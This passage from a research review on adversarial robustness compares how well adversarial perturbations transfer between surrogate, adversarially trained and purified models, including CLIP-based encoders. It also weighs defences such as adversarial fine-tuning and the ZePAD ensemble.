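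The difference between audiobooks and the owner's recordings only partly explains why the attack falls short of full strength. Nafez and colleagues trained another surrogate on the same data and with the same settings as the private model, changing only the random seed. With this surrogate, word error rose to 48.6%, still about 9 points below the 57.5% that an attacker with the private weights could cause. Keeping the training data secret therefore reduced word error by about 4.5 points in this case, and keeping the weights secret reduced it by about 9 more. The same pattern held for the other three combinations they tested.

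These results only partly answer the objection. The private weights still give the owner some protection, but a competent attacker with public recordings can close about 60% of the gap between having only the base model and having full access.

### Training on the wrong kind of perturbation

A defence can also fail because it covers too little of the base model's vulnerable region. Zheng and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10 using either PAP's universal perturbation or DTA's image-specific perturbations, then attacked each model with both methods. They used a perturbation budget of 4 in training and 10 in testing. The table's figures for undefended models come from their main experiments.

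| Base model | DTA accuracy, undefended (%) | DTA accuracy, trained on PAP (%) | DTA accuracy, trained on DTA (%) | Clean accuracy, trained on PAP / DTA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AugReg | 8.06 | 26.25 | 87.75 | 97.69 / 90.5 |
| DINO | 25.18 | 24.35 | 88.13 | 98.28 / 89.08 |
| MAE | 10.08 | 96.25 | 94.52 | 96.45 / 96.44 |

For DINO, training on the universal perturbation gave no protection against DTA, although the same model correctly classified 98.36% of images perturbed by PAP. A developer who tested only against PAP would have missed this weakness.

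MAE is the exception, probably because both attacks work on it mainly through the first layer, so training against one also protects against the other. The type of perturbation thus seems to matter less than whether training covers the part of the network the attacker will use. The broader protection lowered the clean accuracy of AugReg and DINO models by 7 to 9 points.

### Weaknesses that robust models share

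Adversarial training may replace one set of shared weaknesses with another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests whether the perturbations that still fool one model trained to resist attacks also fool others. The study uses a small budget of 4 and only images that every model handles correctly before the attack.

Among four adversarially trained classifiers with different designs, attacks computed on one fooled another on an average of 5.8% of images. Even attacks with full access to these classifiers succeeded on only 14% to 42%, so a transferred attack was on average about 18% as successful as a direct one. By comparison, an attack computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 was only about 3% as successful on other ordinary classifiers as a direct attack would be.

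This comparison depends on dividing by the direct attack's success rate. In absolute terms, a robust ResNet-50's perturbations fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6% of images, about the same as the transfer rate between robust models. Some of the transfer may therefore occur because robust models are good surrogates in general.

The evidence from vision-language models is clearer and more directly relevant to fine-tuning. The study compared CLIP's image encoder with three robust encoders, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP, which other researchers had made by adversarially fine-tuning CLIP. Each encoder supplied image features to the same question-answering system.

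| Surrogate | CLIP (%) | FARE (%) | TeCoA (%) | SimCLIP (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 2.2 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| SimCLIP | 2.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

Adversarial fine-tuning almost eliminated the weaknesses an attacker could find on CLIP itself. But attacks transferred well among the three robust encoders, and FARE's perturbations were about 90% as successful on SimCLIP as SimCLIP's own. The study attributes this to robust training, but the three encoders also started from the same CLIP weights, so inheritance is another possible cause. Adversarially fine-tuning a separately pretrained encoder in the same way would help distinguish between these explanations.

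Attacks already transfer well between purifiers, which try to remove perturbations by blurring, compressing or regenerating an image before it reaches a classifier. An attack computed through one fast purifier succeeded on 80.4% of images on average across eight others and an unprotected classifier. The attacker knew the classifier behind the purifiers, which made the task easier but was not enough by itself. An ordinary attack on the same classifier succeeded on only 6% of images that had passed through DiffPure, one of the stronger purifiers.

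A robust base model still looks like a better choice than an ordinary one. Robust encoders share failures on around a tenth of images, while DTA made most models built on ordinary base models fail on more than 90%. But if many organisations rely on the same robust model, a much stronger attack on it may make them all vulnerable at once, and switching to another model with similar robust training may not help much.

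*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* recommends that developers design their defences to fail in different ways. ZePAD, the defence by Lei, Yang and Zhang, partly does this. It adversarially fine-tunes two public encoders with different pretraining, adds a third encoder trained only on the owner's clean data, and gives more weight to whichever is more confident. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, it raised average clean accuracy on traffic signs from 79.18% to 94.51%. The two public encoders may share more weaknesses than their different pretraining suggests, since both go through adversarial training. The third encoder may improve security more because an attacker cannot download it.
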